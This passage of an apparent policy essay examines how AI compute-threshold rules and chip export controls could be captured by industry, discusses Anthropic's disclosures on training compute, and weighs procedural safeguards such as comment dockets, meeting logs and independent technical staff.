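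Ball's alternative is for government to authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The bodies would compete, so none would have a monopoly on regulation. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Sellers of securities pay the agencies that rate those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Ball includes safeguards against lenient certification, but a private certifier would still depend on developers for both its income and its information.

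The proposal would do little for export controls, because no chipmaker would volunteer for limits on its most profitable sales. It is more plausible for rules on training runs. Ball's description of BIS also supports the more conventional remedy of increasing the agency's funding. He notes that Congress has left it short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems, despite support for chip controls in both parties. An agency in that condition has to rely on industry for expertise, so more funding should reduce the deference he describes.

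### What makes a compute rule easy or hard to bend

A compute threshold is unusually hard to change unnoticed because it is a number. Anyone can see that the European Commission moved its threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 operations. The definitions behind the number are a better target for lobbying, because few outsiders would notice a change in what counts as one operation.

Changing which operations count can weaken a training threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model on text and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds a 10^26 threshold, but a rule that counted only pretraining would leave the model below it. California's SB 53 counts later training too, so a company seeking relief from that law would do better to contest the counting method than the number.

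Having few regulated firms can both raise and lower the risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all raise that risk, and compute regulation involves all three. A few companies can organize easily, and each has a great deal at stake. But they are also easier to watch, and their interests clash more often than those of a large industry, as when cloud companies backed the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed.

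Secrecy is harder to overcome. It extends beyond chip sales and licenses to training runs, since AI developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model. Officials who cannot check a company's figures must either trust or ignore them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs, and proposes that the labs publish several measures, including how they divide their computing power.

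Thresholds also go out of date in two directions. Cheaper computing brings more firms over a fixed line, which is Ball's complaint. As training methods improve, a model of any given ability needs fewer operations, so capable models slip underneath. Ball puts the improvement in algorithms at around 400 percent a year, or a fivefold gain. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with

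10^26 ÷ 5^3 = 8 × 10^23 operations.

At $2 per chip-hour, the price of the run falls from about $140 million to $1.1 million. A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the November 2026 limit on unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies, could finish it in about a month. The estimate assumes that the developer knows the best current methods, which leading laboratories try to keep secret. Lobbyists can therefore cite true facts for a higher or a lower number, and an official without independent data will struggle to weigh them.

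### Who should be able to revise a threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on a narrow way of counting. A reply to that post points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations, since Kaplan said only "most."

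The disclosure matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. A company that trains even one model above the threshold falls under SB 53, but it must publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June.

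Four days earlier, Sacks had objected that the 10^25 threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations used to train leading models. For some leading models, the gap is less than tenfold. Only the companies knew that, and until Anthropic chose to disclose it, legislators had no good way to judge between a critic of the threshold and its sponsor.

Training compute has only ever been a proxy for capability, and Anthropic's data show that it has become a loose one. Kaplan reported that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and the company attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests were run under different settings, so small differences in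 score mean little.

A threshold based on capability would avoid the problem but raise others. Someone has to choose the tests, and developers learn their own models' results first. Anthropic says in its June framework that a capability threshold may make sense over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for companies to limit themselves partly by pretraining results, and objects that this measure ignores reinforcement learning. The objection is correct. Anthropic's own models have also gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, which suggests that each company has a large stake in which measure is chosen.

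Legislatures are too slow to keep revising a compute threshold, and the companies that hold the data have too much interest in the result. An agency could revise it if a legislature fixed the threshold's purpose and the range within which it could move. The agency would need training figures for models below the threshold as well as above it, to judge whether it is still in the right place. The Treasury's investment rule has a similar structure, with a ban at 10^25 operations and a duty to notify at 10^23. A safety law could attach its main duties to 10^26 and require a short confidential report above 10^25. The drawbacks would be paperwork for more companies and a government file that foreign spies would want to obtain.

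McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, Anthropic is lobbying against its immediate interest, though outsiders would need its competitors' figures to confirm this.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The reform that industry wants most is for agencies to publish a proposed rule before making it final, and this would help others too. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the company had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices". Within days of the bill leaking, critics had found enough problems that the company promised changes. The Treasury's investment rule shows that an agency can take comments on a security matter, though the process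 took fourteen months from the first notice to the final text.

Since buyers have reason to stockpile chips only ahead of a stricter rule, BIS could issue stricter rules at once and publish looser ones as proposals. The January 2026 rule on the H200 would then have had a docket for public comments. Congress could also put an end date on interim rules. Under American workplace safety law, an emergency standard takes effect immediately, serves as the proposal for a permanent one, and is supposed to give way to it within six months. Regulators have rarely used that power, partly because courts struck down several of the standards. But an end date would tempt companies to wait for a rule to expire, and more comment rounds would favor the most effective commenters, who in most of the statistical studies are businesses.

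Logging meetings would reveal lobbying that dockets miss. Anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in person about most pending rules must file a summary, generally within two business days. High-level members of the European Commission record their meetings, which allowed one of Wei's interviewees to report that 77 percent of those on AI in 2023 were with industry. A log at BIS alone would do little because the White House and the Treasury have made some of the largest decisions on chips. It would also show who met whom but not what changed as a result, and it could discourage companies from passing on tips about smuggling unless officials could delay or omit those entries.

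Naming commenters in official replies is easy. The FCC names them in the footnotes of its decisions, so a reader can see whether three objections came from three organizations or one. BIS already posts most comments, so naming the commenters in its replies would reveal little new information. Some companies with Chinese customers might still suggest fewer ways to close loopholes, or make those suggestions only in confidential versions of their comments. Names would also encourage people to assume that a cited commenter had won a change, so replies would be more useful if they also identified the clause that changed.

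A marked-up comparison of a rule's draft and final text would show what changed during White House review. Executive Order 12866, which has governed that review since 1993, directs agencies to identify the substantive changes for the public. The order exempts military and foreign affairs rules but not rules on exporting non-defense goods, so it appears to cover many chip rules. The Government Accountability Office has found agencies' compliance uneven. A mark-up of the October 2023 rule would probably have shown the text of the note that the Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have deleted. Publication could make officials less candid in writing, since they may settle more by telephone, and some edits would reveal intelligence. Releasing the comparison a year later, with those edits removed, would address most of the intelligence concern.

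Technical staff who don't depend on industry are more expensive and probably more valuable, because they could check a company's claim about a chip or a training run before it reached a draft. Capable people are difficult but possible to recruit, and Ball acknowledges that the American and British AI safety institutes found some. People without industry ties are rarer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. One congressional veteran told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise makes the strictest forms of regulation less likely, which may reflect better judgment, closer ties to industry or both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people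 they inspect.

Staff also need the right to use what they see. When Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access in October 2026, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company has fair reasons to hide its methods from rivals, but government inspectors with legal powers could read the evidence without the company's consent, even if the public could not.

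Scheduled reviews would keep thresholds current, but without independent staff they may only give industry regular occasions to lobby. Banking is a cautionary example. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had urged Congress to raise the threshold. His bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser standards. The Clean Air Act is a better model. It requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, and to explain any departure from that advice. The EPA often misses the deadline, and lawsuits have forced it to act. A similar duty at BIS would need another means of enforcement, because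 courts can rarely review the agency's actions.

Few people outside the industry can afford to spend weeks preparing comments on performance density, and paying for public-interest comments would address that imbalance. California's utility regulator pays consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision, and utility customers bear the cost. The Federal Trade Commission tried a similar program in the 1970s, but critics complained that it funded groups that already agreed with the agency, and Congress scaled it back in 1980. Paying after the decision, by a published standard, reduces the risk of such favoritism but shuts out groups that cannot wait for the money. For chip rules, a few grants for university engineers to check formulas and definitions would cost little, and recipients should have to disclose any industry funding.
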